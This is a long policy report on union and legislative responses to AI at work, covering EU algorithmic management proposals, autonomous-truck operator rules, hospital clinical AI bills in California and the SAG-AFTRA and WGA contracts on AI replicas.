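The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), which represents national federations and Europe-wide industry unions, wants a directive specifically on algorithmic management. A directive is an EU law that each member country must implement through its own legislation. In a letter to members of the European Parliament, ETUC (2025) asked for human oversight of all AI-driven decisions and a "key role" for unions in introducing, using and managing these systems. Unions and employers would negotiate rules on data, surveillance and how companies deploy AI. ETUC also asked for protection against displacement and the loss of skills.

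In its reply to a European Commission consultation, ETUC (2026) cited an EU survey in which only 18% of workers said their employer had explained its digital technologies in detail, including the drawbacks and workers' rights. This is good evidence that employers communicate badly. Some of the ETUC's other examples are less relevant, such as the algorithm that downgraded British pupils' exam results in 2020, which overrode teachers' judgement but did not manage the teachers themselves.

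In December 2025, the European Parliament backed much of the ETUC's programme in a resolution, *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025), which passed by 451 votes to 45, with 153 abstentions. The table compares the resolution's requests with the AI Act.

| | AI Act | Parliament's request |
|---|---|---|
| Software covered | AI systems classed as high-risk | Automated monitoring and decision systems, whether or not they use AI |
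| Before use | Inform workers | Inform workers, and consult their representatives if the system affects pay, evaluation, tasks or hours |
| Hiring, dismissal, pay and discipline | Human oversight of the system | A human always makes the decision, and another human review is available |
| Monitoring bans | AI that infers emotions, with exceptions | Also covers private messages, off-duty data and predictions of union activity |

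The resolution asks that employers be required to consult representatives, but not that representatives get a German-style right to block a system. The text is also weaker than the committee draft. Agence Europe's *European Parliament called on European Commission for a ‘proposal’* reports that the European People's Party, the Parliament's largest group, got the word "legislative" removed, so the Parliament asked only for a "proposal".

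The change may matter little, because the Commission, which drafts EU laws, said it would respond with a legislative act after consulting unions and employers. But it said little about what the act would contain, as Agence Europe's *Algorithmic management at work, European Commission keeps its intentions vague* reflects. The Commission plans to include algorithmic management in a broader Quality Jobs Act, and held a second consultation from July to September 2026. The ETUC complained that the options still included non-binding measures, according to a statement published by industriAll Europe, the European federation of manufacturing unions.

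At the end of November 2026, the responsible commissioner, Roxana Mînzatu, hoped that the Commission would adopt the proposal in early December. Workers would not benefit for years, because the Parliament and national governments must first agree on a text and each country must then implement it. The Platform Work Directive took five years from the Commission's proposal to the deadline for national laws. At that pace, a directive proposed in December 2026 would not bind employers until the end of 2031.

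Unions and employers can also negotiate an EU-wide agreement themselves, but the ETUC has reason to doubt that this will work. The two sides negotiated over telework and the right to disconnect for 13 months in 2022 and 2023. According to the ETUC, the employers' organisations withdrew at the final stage.

### The TUC's draft bill in Britain

Britain is outside the EU, so a new directive would not apply there. In April 2024 the TUC published its own draft law, the Artificial Intelligence (Regulation and Employment Rights) Bill. It wrote the bill with specialist barristers and an advisory committee that included the professional body for personnel managers and MPs from several parties.

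The bill covered "high-risk" decisions, meaning those with legal or similarly significant effects on workers. Employers would have had to assess a system's risks, consult workers and their unions at least a month before using it, and keep a register of their systems. Workers would have been able to ask for a personal explanation of a decision and for a human to reconsider it. A dismissal that relied unfairly on AI would have been automatically unfair.

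The bill would also have given unions access to the data about their members that employers feed into AI systems. This goes further than an individual right to an explanation. One courier may not be able to tell whether an algorithm's decision was a one-off, but a union with data on 500 couriers could find out whether the algorithm gives worse routes to people who have taken sick leave.

No government adopted the bill. The Conservatives, in power when the TUC published it, preferred to rely on existing regulators. Labour had promised to make employers consult and negotiate with unions before introducing surveillance technology, but its Employment Rights Act 2025 contained neither that duty nor the TUC's rules on AI. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 instead allowed fully automated decisions in more circumstances, although people can still contest them and ask for human intervention.

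The TUC now puts more effort into bargaining, and it has a 2025 strategy on how workers should share in AI's gains. In early 2026, its newsletter *Workers and Machines* reported a "massive uptick" in unions' AI activity and continued lobbying on surveillance. But unions often lack the staff for this work, and a legal right to negotiate over a system is less useful if nobody at the union has time to study it. Between September 2025 and April 2026, the TUC and the campaign group Connected by Data ran monthly workshops for nine education unions and found that most had no job dedicated to AI.

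### How common AI agreements are

Eurofound, an EU agency that studies working conditions, reports that 20% of service-sector unions have an agreement covering AI and 42% are in discussions or negotiations. The figures come from *Collective Bargaining Practices on AI and Algorithmic Management in European Services Sectors*, a survey by Brunnerová, Ceccon and colleagues for UNI Europa, a federation of service workers' unions, and the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German foundation close to the Social Democrats.

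The survey ran from May to September 2023 and received 148 responses from union officials in 32 countries. Only 90 answered the question about agreements. Of these, 20% (about 18 people) said they had one, 69% said they did not and 11% didn't know. In the survey, 42% said they were bargaining on AI, but the researchers caution that this may include talks short of formal collective bargaining.

The percentages also cannot be generalised to European unions as a whole. Philipp, who works for the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, describes the survey as non-representative. More than a quarter of the responses came from France and Belgium, and officials interested in AI were probably more likely to reply. Agreements were uncommon in 2023 even among the unions that responded, but the survey is too old to show how common they are now.

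Its answers about what unions bargained over are more useful. Unions had concentrated on subjects where the law already helped them. For example, 43% negotiated over compliance with data protection rules. Only 13% negotiated over a right to challenge automated decisions, although another 68% wanted to. Many also wanted access to an outside data expert, which German works councils already have.

National data suggest that bargaining over AI is growing but still uncommon. Eurofound reports that the share of French company agreements mentioning AI doubled between 2018 and 2023. In Spain, 110 of 1,773 collective agreements dealt with new technology in 2023, and fewer may have mentioned AI. An agreement that mentions AI doesn't necessarily restrict employers. Ireland's public service agreement for 2024–2026, for example, commits unions to cooperate with the use of AI to deliver services.

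### A Danish agreement, clause by clause

The Hilfr2 agreement of 2024 has unusually specific terms. Hilfr is a Danish platform through which customers book cleaners, and 3F is Denmark's largest union. Eurofound describes five main provisions:

1. **Employment status.** All cleaners are employees. An earlier agreement had allowed some to work as independent contractors, who would have had no claim to the protections below.
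2. **Responsibility.** Hilfr is fully responsible for what its algorithms decide, such as who gets a job or how a cleaner's performance rates. It cannot blame the software.
3. **Explanation.** Hilfr must explain and justify these decisions, including the basis for them, and deal with any harm that its digital procedures cause.
4. **Disputes.** Workers can contest a decision through Denmark's labour dispute system, so Hilfr doesn't have the last word.
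5. **Access to the union.** Hilfr's platform carries a link to a "digital clubhouse" run by 3F, where cleaners can get advice, elect representatives and discuss conditions without the company watching.

If a cleaner stops receiving bookings after one customer leaves a bad rating, she can ask Hilfr why, and the company has to give reasons. If she thinks the rating was unfair, 3F can help her take the case to an outside body. In the clubhouse, she may also learn that the same thing has happened to colleagues she might otherwise never meet, since they work alone in private homes.

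Hilfr2 offers workers an appeal that California's SB 947 does not, but it covers only one small company, and its protections mostly apply after the algorithm has made a decision. Workers who want a say in how a system is designed need something closer to a German works agreement. The Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung describes one that covers a whole group of companies and sets up an AI ethics board to monitor compliance and develop the rules further.

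### Humanoid robots at Hyundai

South Korea's best-known dispute is over robots that could replace workers. In January 2026 Hyundai Motor Group presented a new version of Atlas, a humanoid robot made by its subsidiary Boston Dynamics. Hyundai planned to use the robots at its car plant in the US state of Georgia from 2028, first to sort parts and by 2030 to do assembly work. It also planned a factory able to make 30,000 robots a year.

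The union at Hyundai's Korean plants, which has about 40,000 members, responded that not one robot would enter the workplace without its agreement. It argued that the company wanted to save on wages. It calculated that staffing one position around the clock takes three workers and costs about 300 million won (roughly $200,000) a year, while a robot needs only maintenance after purchase. President Lee Jae Myung, a former labour lawyer, disagreed with the union and said that society could not avoid the change and would have to adapt.

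The union has more bargaining power than most. Its contract already provides for talks about new technology, and a strike at Hyundai is very expensive for the company. The Yellow Envelope law, in force since March 2026, also widened the definition of a labour dispute to include management decisions that affect working conditions. The labour ministry's guidance distinguishes between an investment decision and the layoffs or transfers that follow from it. A strike over job security after the robots arrive is therefore easier to defend legally than one over the decision to buy them.

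But the union's agreement doesn't apply in Georgia, where Hyundai planned to use the robots first. The union had already complained that expanding the Georgia plant would take production away from Korea. If the union keeps robots out of Korean factories and they work well in America, Hyundai will have another reason to move production to America. The union's power to refuse robots is thus most valuable for negotiating job guarantees while Hyundai still needs its Korean plants.

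### Pay software at IBM Japan

In 2019 IBM Japan began using IBM's Watson AI system to help managers set raises. A union at the company asked what data the system used and what output managers saw. IBM refused to say, and in April 2020 the union filed a complaint with Tokyo's labour relations commission, arguing that the company had failed to bargain in good faith.

The two sides settled in August 2024. IBM agreed to give the union a list of the 40 items that the system considered and to explain how they related to its assessment criteria. The union could then question whether a particular item was a fair basis for pay. But the union had waited more than four years for the list, and managers may have used the system in several rounds of raises in the meantime. In Germany, the works council could have demanded this information before IBM switched the system on.

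### Employers' objections about delay and cost

Employers argue that negotiation makes it slow and expensive to introduce useful technology. German companies complain most about the breadth of the monitoring rule. Because almost all modern software records who uses it, a routine update can require the council's consent. A conciliation case may take months, while a competitor in another country may already be using the tool, and the employer pays for both the board and the council's expert.

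The BDA, Germany's main employers' confederation, has long wanted to restrict the rule to systems whose actual purpose is monitoring. But according to Eurofound, both the BDA and the DGB union federation see company and collective agreements as decisive tools for shaping AI at work.

At EU level, employers object to additional law. BusinessEurope (2026), which represents European employers, told the Commission that good jobs are "a result of competitiveness". Before the Parliament's vote, business associations and large companies warned that rules on algorithmic management would add complexity and risk "duplication and incoherence" (MLex, *Business groups urge EU lawmakers to reject call to regulate AI*, 2025). The concern about overlap is reasonable because an employer might have to explain the same system under the AI Act, the GDPR and a new directive. The EU could reduce the burden by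 accepting one notice for all three.

Unions reply that employers cause much of the delay by involving staff only after they have bought a product. A framework agreement can also reduce delays by setting general rules once, so that a translation tool needs only a quick check and the council can concentrate on software that scores or disciplines people. Unions add that workers are more likely to use a system properly if they trust it.

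There is limited evidence for this. The Social Europe article cites an OECD experiment in which workers, managers and works councils at three German manufacturers discussed how to introduce technology. They arrived at designs judged to improve job quality without losing the productivity gains. Three firms are too few to generalise from, and a favourable assessment of a design is weaker evidence than measured results from a working system.

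The employers' objection is strongest for ordinary software that has little effect on anyone's job, and German law could exempt more of it without much harm to workers. The objection is weaker for systems that influence pay or dismissal, where a few months' delay does little harm compared with years of unfair decisions. Delay matters most in industries where production can move, as at Hyundai. A hospital or local council cannot relocate to avoid its union, so its staff can insist on negotiation with less risk to their jobs.

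## Keeping a qualified person in the job

California's SB 947 adds a human check to some disciplinary decisions and dismissals. Some unions want a law or contract to go further and reserve the work itself for a trained person. Drivers' and nurses' unions argue that a machine's mistake can kill someone, and professors' unions argue that teaching depends on human judgement. Critics reply that these unions are protecting jobs in the name of safety. Whether that criticism is fair depends on the job, because the evidence that a human improves the work is much stronger for some jobs than for others.

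### A safety operator in every driverless vehicle

The International Brotherhood of Teamsters, whose members include truck and delivery drivers, wants a national rule requiring a human operator in all autonomous vehicles, according to Axios' *CEO of self-driving truck company rejects Teamsters demand for human operators* (2025). Bomey (2026) reports in *Why unions are split over AI as data centers take off* that the union's president, Sean O'Brien, is campaigning to keep robotaxis and autonomous trucks off the streets unless they carry a "safety operator". The AFL-CIO's transport department (TTD) takes a similar position on buses and trains, saying in a statement to the Senate that operators "will always be necessary" on autonomous public transit vehicles (TTD, 2026).

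A Colorado bill from 2025 would have required a person with a commercial driving licence to sit in a self-driving truck, watch the system and step in to prevent unsafe or illegal driving. Someone on board could also, within minutes, move a vehicle that has stopped in the wrong place. Peter Finn, a Teamsters leader in California, points to driverless cars that blocked emergency crews and to Waymo taxis that a San Francisco power cut left stuck in the road.

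Preventing a sudden crash is harder, because people are bad at watching a machine that rarely fails. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety operator was looking at a phone. The National Transportation Safety Board blamed the operator's inattention and criticised Uber for doing too little to prevent it. An operator is therefore more useful when a vehicle is stuck or can't work out how to proceed than in the second before a collision.

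A witness quoted in Overdrive's *Trucker to Congress* compared trucks with airliners, which have had automation for decades but must still carry at least two pilots. The comparison only partly works, because pilots share the work of flying and an aircraft in trouble cannot pull over.

Developers say too many people die on the roads to justify keeping human drivers once the technology is safer. Chris Urmson, chief executive of the driverless truck company Aurora, calls trucking "a very dangerous job" with many health problems. Land Line's *Recent incidents in Texas show need for AV laws* reports that Jeff Farrah, head of the industry's trade association, told senators that today's truckers will be able to retire as truckers. Finn replies that the technology's whole "value proposition" is to get rid of the driver.

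Finn is right about the business model, since a company that must pay someone to sit in the cab loses much of the saving. Farrah may still be right about the next few years. Aurora has about 100 trucks and hopes to have thousands within five years, while the United States has about 3.6 million professional truck drivers. But an autonomous truck can drive past the 11-hour legal limit for human drivers, so each one could replace more than one person.

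### What the Teamsters have won and lost

The union has had more success in blocking bills that would legalise driverless vehicles than in passing bills that require an operator.

| Measure | What it would do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| California AB 2286 (2024) | Require a trained operator in heavy autonomous trucks | Legislature passed it, Newsom vetoed it |
| Colorado bill (2025) | Require a licensed driver in autonomous commercial vehicles | Legislature passed it, Governor Jared Polis vetoed it |
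| Colorado HB 26-1286 (2026) | Let voters decide whether to require operators in vehicles over 26,000 pounds | Failed in the House |
| California vehicle rules (2026) | End the ban on heavy driverless vehicles | Regulator adopted them in April, Teamsters sued in August |
| BUILD America 250 Act (2026) | Create national rules for autonomous trucks, with a human on board only in some cases | House committee approved it 62–2 in May |

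Polis argued that a rule requiring an operator could slow innovation that might make roads safer, according to Land Line's *Autonomous trucks spark state-by-state fight over safety and jobs* (2026). But by May 2026, bills to expand driverless vehicles had stalled in at least eight states, including New York and Virginia. Bloomberg Government's *Push for Driverless Car Legalization Stalls in States Nationwide* (2026) reports that groups tied to the Teamsters and the AFL-CIO had used worries about jobs, road safety and local control to block them.

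The California lawsuit is mainly about procedure. State law requires an economic study of any regulation expected to cost or benefit the state more than $50 million in a year. The union's lawyer puts the cost of the new rules above $280 million in the first year and says the Department of Motor Vehicles never completed the study. The union wants the court to rescind the rules until the department does so, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California regulators rushed their decision on driverless trucks, Teamsters’ lawsuit says* (2026). William Riggs, who studies autonomous vehicles at the University of San Francisco, replied that the department had spent more than a year on proposals, hearings and revisions. The rules require testing with a safety driver and 500,000 miles of driving at each stage of certification.

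The federal bill would give the Department of Transportation two years to write a safety standard. Manufacturers would then certify their own trucks with a "safety case", a documented argument that the truck is at least as safe as one with a human driver. The bill would require a person on board for some hazardous loads and for vehicles that mainly carry children, but not on every truck, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework For Commercial Motor Vehicles* (2026). Anyone who drives a truck remotely would need a commercial licence and would have to be in the United States or its territories, as FreightWaves' *BUILD America 250 Act hands AV trucks a fed framework* explains.

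It would also remove an older rule that incidentally protects drivers' jobs. When a truck breaks down, someone must put warning devices on the road around it, so a truck with nobody on board cannot comply. In 2025 Aurora won a waiver to use flashing beacons on the cab instead, which it must renew every three months. Reason's *House Transportation Bill Eliminates Obscure Rule That Effectively Bans Driverless Trucks* (2026) calls the safety case for the old devices weak. Its evidence includes studies submitted by Aurora and Waymo themselves, in which motorists reacted similarly to both kinds of warning.

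The Washington Examiner opinion article *Embracing the future* argues that operator rules are really meant to protect existing jobs. The Teamsters are fairly open about that aim. In Teamsters Joint Council 25's *Illinois Teamsters Demand Lawmakers Reject Anti-Worker Waymo Bill* (2026), a member asks whether lawmakers will protect good jobs "or replace them with machines".

The union's wish to protect jobs doesn't make its safety argument wrong, and some people without a stake in drivers' jobs agree with part of it. Alabama's transport department, for example, asked for a human driver in trucks with oversized or overweight loads. The union weakens its position by saying that operators will "always" be necessary, because then no crash record could justify removing them.

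### How driverless cars compare with human drivers

The best crash evidence comes from Waymo's robotaxis. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covers trips with nobody at the wheel in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?* (Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues, 2024) uses insurance claims instead.

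| | Kusano and colleagues | Di Lillo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 56.7 million, to January 2025 | 25.3 million, to July 2024 |
| Comparison group | Estimated crash rates for human drivers on surface streets in the same areas | Claims against human drivers in the same areas |
| Main results | 85% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries, 92% fewer with injured pedestrians | 88% fewer claims for property damage, 92% fewer for injuries |
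| Who did the study | Waymo employees | Employees of Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re |

Waymo has since published figures for more than 100 million miles, with similar reductions. The company has an interest in the results, but it must report crashes to the federal government and it publishes its data, so outsiders can check much of the work. Small errors in the human estimates also could not explain differences this large. The result for serious injuries is less precise because it is based on very few crashes, and 56.7 million miles are too few for a useful comparison of deaths.

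These studies also miss some of what worries the unions, such as a taxi that blocks an ambulance without causing a crash. Land Line reports that Waymo cars in Austin illegally passed school buses, stopped inside a railway crossing gate and got in the way of emergency vehicles during a mass shooting. In July 2026 the Trump administration was drafting safety requirements to address such mishaps, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026).

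The evidence is now strongly against the claim that removing the driver from robotaxis on city streets makes injuries more likely, but it is much less informative about trucks. A loaded truck can weigh 80,000 pounds, takes far longer to stop and spends most of its time at motorway speeds, which neither study covered. The companies now developing driverless trucks use different software from Waymo, which closed its own trucking division. The comparison group would also have to change, because a driverless truck should be at least as safe as a licensed professional, which is a harder standard to meet than the average motorist.

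The fleets are also too small for crash statistics to show whether self-driving trucks are safer than human drivers. If each of Aurora's 100 or so trucks drove 100,000 miles a year, the fleet would cover 10 million miles. American trucks have between one and two fatal crashes per 100 million miles, so a fleet of that size with ordinary human drivers would average one every five to ten years. Several years without a death would therefore prove very little. Riggs rightly points out that human truckers fall asleep and get distracted. That is a good reason to test self-driving trucks, but it doesn't show that they are already safer.

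### Automation terms at the East and Gulf coast ports

The International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), which represents dockworkers from Maine to Texas, has relied more on its contract than on legislation. In June 2024 it broke off talks with the employers' group, the United States Maritime Alliance, over a gate in Mobile, Alabama, that processed trucks without union labour. About 45,000 members went on strike on October 1 and returned to work after three days, when the employers offered a 62% raise over six years. The two sides postponed the question of automation until January.

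They reached a deal on January 8, 2025, a week before a second strike could have begun, and members ratified it in February. The contract runs until September 30, 2030. It keeps the ban on fully automated equipment, meaning machines that work without human involvement. Employers can introduce semi-automated equipment only after agreeing with the union on staffing and worker protections. Press reports at the time said a port could add cranes that do some tasks by themselves if it hired a worker for each new crane.

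That staffing rule is job protection, and the ILA largely presented it that way. It is based on the number of cranes, not on any measure of danger. Automation can make a port safer for the remaining workers, since an operator in a control room is farther from moving containers. The reasonable objection to the dockworkers is therefore the cost, which importers and consumers partly pay. Donald Trump, then president-elect, sided with the union on this in December 2024, saying that the savings from automation were nowhere near the harm to workers.

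### The evidence behind nurses' complaints

Nurses have a stronger claim that their presence protects other people, but there is little evidence about the software they complain about. Staffing software estimates patients' needs from their records, and a manager can use the estimates to decide how many nurses to put on a shift. If a confused patient keeps trying to climb out of bed and the nurse has been too busy to record it, the software will underestimate the patient's needs and the ward may be short of staff that night. Automated handover summaries have a similar weakness, because they leave out what nobody wrote down.

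In early 2024 the union National Nurses United surveyed more than 2,300 nurses. About half said their employer used software to work out how much care patients needed, and 69% of those said its results differed from their own assessments. The respondents chose to take part, so they may not represent nurses in general. The survey also doesn't show whether the nurses or the software were right, or whether any patient was harmed.

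Independent research on another kind of hospital software is more informative. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested a tool that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Across more than 38,000 hospital stays in Michigan, the tool missed two thirds of the patients who developed sepsis, even though it raised alerts for 18% of all patients, so nurses could not safely rely on the lack of an alert to rule sepsis out.

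But Adams, Henry and colleagues (2022, *Nature Medicine*) found that a different sepsis tool was useful. Patients were less likely to die in hospital if a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. The study wasn't a randomised trial, so better care in general may partly explain the result. Together, the two studies support keeping a clinician who can disagree with the software. The second also supports the hospitals' worry about staff who ignore a good warning.

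Hsu reported that the nurses' campaign has won negotiations at some hospitals but hasn't stopped hospitals from using these systems. In early September 2026, members of the California Nurses Association, an affiliate of National Nurses United, picketed Kaiser hospitals over AI, according to KALW's *This bill could put limits on AI in healthcare* (2026). By then the association had also got two bills through the California legislature.

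### AB 1979 became law and AB 2575 did not

Newsom signed AB 1979 on September 30, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026) contains the text, which concerns "clinical decision support systems", AI that helps decide on diagnosis, treatment or the timing of care. When such a system informs a patient's care, a hospital or clinic must take "reasonable steps" to ensure that a licensed professional can still exercise independent judgement. The hospital or clinic may not let AI alone perform any clinical function that the law reserves for licensed people, or use AI to guide unlicensed staff through one. Medical boards and other licensing boards enforce these rules.

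Under AB 1979, a hospital could still use software to flag a patient for possible sepsis, but it could not let the software make the diagnosis alone or direct an unlicensed assistant through an assessment that requires a nurse. Hospital groups, health plans and technology companies objected that the bill's definition of AI could cover tools that other laws already regulate. The final text exempts appointment management, reminders and documentation that needs no professional judgement, which partly addresses the objection.

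AB 1979 may not cover the nurses' main complaint. California sets minimum numbers of nurses per patient, and hospitals must add more when patients are sicker, so staffing software can still influence how many nurses work above the minimum. A program that only estimates nursing hours arguably doesn't aid decisions about diagnosis, treatment or the timing of care, in which case the law doesn't cover it.

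The final version of AB 2575 would have barred employers from punishing a worker "based solely on" a decision to override or follow a clinical system (GovBuddy, *AB 2575*, 2026). A worker could have complained to the Labor Commissioner. The bill also covered cases where a tool wrongly rated a patient as low-risk, a nurse accepted the rating, and the injured patient sued. The tool's developer could not have escaped liability by arguing that the nurse's failure to override the tool was the real cause, but it could still have argued that the nurse shared the blame.

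In August a coalition of hospitals, physicians and insurers argued in the California Hospital Association's *Vote NO on AB 2575* (2026) that the bill would give workers "unrestrained authority" to override software and stop employers from correcting their mistakes. This overstated the final text, which still required workers to meet the normal standard of care and follow their employer's procedures, except for any that required them to defer to the software. The coalition had more success with its complaint about paperwork. According to CalMatters (2026), earlier versions would have made hospitals give staff information about their clinical systems, but the legislature removed those duties before the final vote.

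Newsom vetoed AB 2575 on the day he signed AB 1979. He objected that the "solely based on" standard was impractical and that the Labor Commissioner lacks the medical expertise to judge standards of care, according to Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026). The first objection is sound, because a hospital that wanted to punish a nurse for an override could usually find another reason, such as a late entry in a patient's record. On the second, the bill explicitly did not require the commissioner to rule on the standard of care, but it would have been difficult to tell a genuine clinical reason from a pretext without knowing what good care looked like.

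Employers in California will therefore have to let nurses use their judgement, but nurses will have no specific protection if an employer punishes them for using it. They will have to rely on general whistleblower law or a union contract.

These bills are less open to the charge of disguised job protection than the Teamsters' demand is. National Nurses United's *Nurses celebrate final passage of landmark A.I. bills* quotes Lorena Gonzalez of the California Federation of Labor Unions as saying that AB 2575 would ensure that AI tools "do not replace our jobs", but nothing in the final text limited layoffs or set staffing levels. If AI only assists clinicians, as the hospitals say, AB 1979 should be only a small burden on them.

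### SB 928 and teaching at California State University

SB 928, which Newsom signed in August 2026, comes closer to protecting jobs directly, as its supporters say. It covers California State University, the largest public four-year university in the country, with 22 campuses. The law requires the instructor of record for each course to be a qualified person, along with every professor, lecturer, librarian, counsellor and coach. Staff may still use AI tools to help with their work. The law extends similar ones that California passed for its community colleges in 2024 and 2025.

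California State University alarmed its professors in February 2025 by announcing a contract worth about $17 million to give students and staff access to ChatGPT. Cases of AI replacing professors were rare. According to CalMatters' *Cal State faculty push to prevent AI tools from replacing them* (2026), the California Faculty Association complained in 2025 that the Sacramento campus was considering chatbots that would draw on professors' course material. The university denied this. Kevin Wehr, who leads the union's bargaining team, said he worried about acting too late.

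SB 928 passed the Senate 37–0, and the Assembly Committee on Higher Education's *SB 928* (2026) lists no registered opposition. The university took no position. The bill may have met little opposition partly because it requires so little. Each course must have a human instructor, but SB 928 doesn't limit how many students that instructor has or how much of the teaching and marking a chatbot does. A campus could replace five lecturers with one professor and several chatbots and still comply.

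The union's settlement with the Sacramento campus in March 2026 does more to address that risk. The campus agreed not to introduce bots whose primary purpose is to do union members' work or to evaluate faculty without first meeting and conferring with the union. This protects tasks as well as job titles, but it applies to only one campus and gives the union a right to talks without a veto.

The supporters' case about quality is less certain than they suggest. Gonzalez said there was "no question" that students learn best from human educators (Office of Senator Sabrina Cervantes, *Cervantes’ Bill to Prevent California State University Faculty from Being Replaced*). But *AI Tutoring Outperforms In-class Active Learning* (Kestin, Miller and colleagues, 2025) found, in a randomised trial with 194 physics students at Harvard, that students learned more from an AI tutor, and in less time, than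 from a well-taught class on the same material. However, physics teachers had designed the tutor and written its step-by-step solutions, and the trial covered only two lessons. It did not test whether a chatbot could keep a struggling student enrolled for four years, which is closer to what the faculty union says its members do.

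## Consent and payment for writers, performers and journalists

The Sacramento professors objected partly because the chatbots would have drawn on their own course material. Unions of writers, performers and journalists give that kind of objection priority. Their members' work survives as scripts, recordings and articles, which a company can use to train a model or to copy a particular person, so an actor can lose a part to a digital copy of herself. Driving data can also train a self-driving truck, but nobody would recognise an individual driver in the way it drives.

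Residuals also give these unions a precedent. Film and television contracts have long required these payments when a performance or script is reused, for example when a series moves to a streaming service. SAG-AFTRA, the American union for about 160,000 actors, broadcasters and other performers, wants similar rules for AI. *A.I. Digital Replicas* (2024), its guide for members, compares consent for a digital copy with the existing rules on reusing clips. In the guide, the union also accepts that the employer owns the copy. Screenwriters and staff journalists are in much the same position, because the studio or publisher usually owns the copyright in what they write. The control these unions claim is therefore mostly a contractual limit on how employers use property they own.

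### What the 2023 strikes won

American screenwriters struck for 148 days in 2023. The actors' strike lasted 118 days, according to TAG24's *Hollywood studios and actors' union agree to new AI protections*. AI was one of several issues. The Authors Guild's *SAG-AFTRA Agreement Establishes Important AI Safeguards* describes an accusation that studios wanted to scan background actors, pay them for half a day and then use the scans for any purpose, including training AI. The studios denied this and said their proposal covered only the film for which they had hired the actor.

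The Writers Guild of America (WGA) contract stops studios from treating an AI model as an author. AI-generated text doesn't count as literary material, so a studio cannot use an AI draft to take away a writer's credit or the pay that depends on it. Writers may use AI if the company agrees, but the company cannot require them to. The company must also tell writers when material it gives them came from AI. The law firm DLA Piper (2023) noted that the two sides didn't settle whether studios could use old scripts for training, though the guild kept the right to challenge it.

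The actors' contract dealt mainly with digital replicas, which are copies of a performer's voice or likeness made with AI or other technology. Producers needed the actor's consent to create a replica and to use it. If they used it in the film they made it for, they had to estimate how many days the actor would have worked and pay her daily rate for those days, according to LAist. They did not need her consent to use a replica to dub her into another language. To use a wholly artificial character in a human role, they only had to notify the union and bargain with it.

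### Pay by the line in video games

Video-game performers have a separate contract, and SAG-AFTRA called a strike over it on July 26, 2024, after more than 18 months of talks. The union said the companies had rejected its proposals on consent, pay and transparency. During the strike it signed agreements covering 80 games and presented them as proof that its terms were affordable. The agreements showed this for those games, but the largest publishers had not signed.

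The strike ended in July 2025, when 95% of voting members approved a new agreement, according to GamesBeat's *SAG-AFTRA union members approve end of strike with game firms over AI*. Performers must give consent in a separate document or a separately signed rider that includes a reasonably specific description of the use. For most uses, an employer can't get consent for future games when it first hires a performer. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Inside the New SAG-AFTRA Interactive Media Agreement* explains that employers pay for a voice replica by the line, at about ten words a line, so a performer whose replica speaks 300 new words is paid for about 30 lines.

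A chatbot that talks to players has no fixed script to count, so the agreement sets a higher minimum of 7.5 times the standard rate, as GamesBeat's *SAG-AFTRA board approves agreement with game companies on AI and new contract* reported. Within 90 days of a game's release, the employer must report which characters used a replica and how it calculated the pay. This is valuable because a performer would struggle to find every generated line in a large game herself. Performers can also suspend their consent during a strike.

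A family's consent to an AI copy of a performer's voice does not cover other actors whose work the copy may replace. In May 2025, Epic Games and Disney put a talking Darth Vader into *Fortnite*, using an AI version of James Earl Jones's voice with his family's permission. Libnanews' *Répliques numériques à Hollywood* reports that the actors' union accepted the family's right to agree. But the union complained to the National Labor Relations Board that Llama Productions, the company that had signed the union contract, had acted without giving notice or bargaining when it replaced work that other actors, such as those who imitate Vader, could have done.

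### Training and synthetic performers in the 2026 contracts

The writers ratified a new contract on April 24, 2026, and the actors followed in June, according to the Associated Press's *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers* (2026). Both contracts run for four years instead of the usual three. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval* gives the actors' turnout as 19%, so the majority of over 91% is weak evidence of what most members think.

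The unions won information about AI training but no guaranteed payment for it. WGA tells its members that companies must notify the guild in writing if they license writers' work to train a commercial generative AI system. The guild can then ask to discuss the licence, including possible payment for writers. The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract* called this "slightly more onerous" for studios, which is about right, because a studio could meet the guild, refuse to pay and go ahead with the licence.

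The actors' version has further gaps. According to the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026), it applies when a producer receives payment from an unaffiliated company to train a publicly available AI product. Under this clause, a studio would not have to tell the union if it trained a private model on its own films or licensed them to an AI division of its parent company. The second gap matters at a company like Amazon, which both makes films and develops AI.

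The actors made more progress on "synthetics", AI-generated characters who look human but don't resemble any identifiable person. Requiring consent doesn't help here because there is nobody to ask. The issue became urgent after publicity about Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated "actress". Observers expected SAG-AFTRA to demand that producers pay what a human would have earned in the role into a fund, an idea nicknamed the "Tilly Tax". Studio sources told TheWrap (*SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections*) that this was a nonstarter because their use of synthetics was still hypothetical.

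The union already had a model for such a payment in its 2025 contract for commercials. A producer who uses a synthetic performer alongside a human actor on camera owes one and a half session fees plus pension and health contributions, according to DLA Piper (2025).

The rule for film and television producers is vaguer. They agreed that they don't intend to use a synthetic performer in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value" compared with both a live actor and a digital replica. They must notify the union and bargain before using one. If the union thinks a producer has broken these commitments, it can go to arbitration and seek more than a human actor would have earned.

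The contract doesn't define "significant additional value". Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, SAG-AFTRA's chief negotiator, argues that this uncertainty will itself deter studios. He expects bargaining and arbitration to take about a month, a serious delay for a film with a booked crew. In an interview with the news agency AFP, published by TAG24, he acknowledged that the rule is not a complete ban. Its strength will depend on the first few arbitrations, because studios would learn from a small award that synthetics are cheap.

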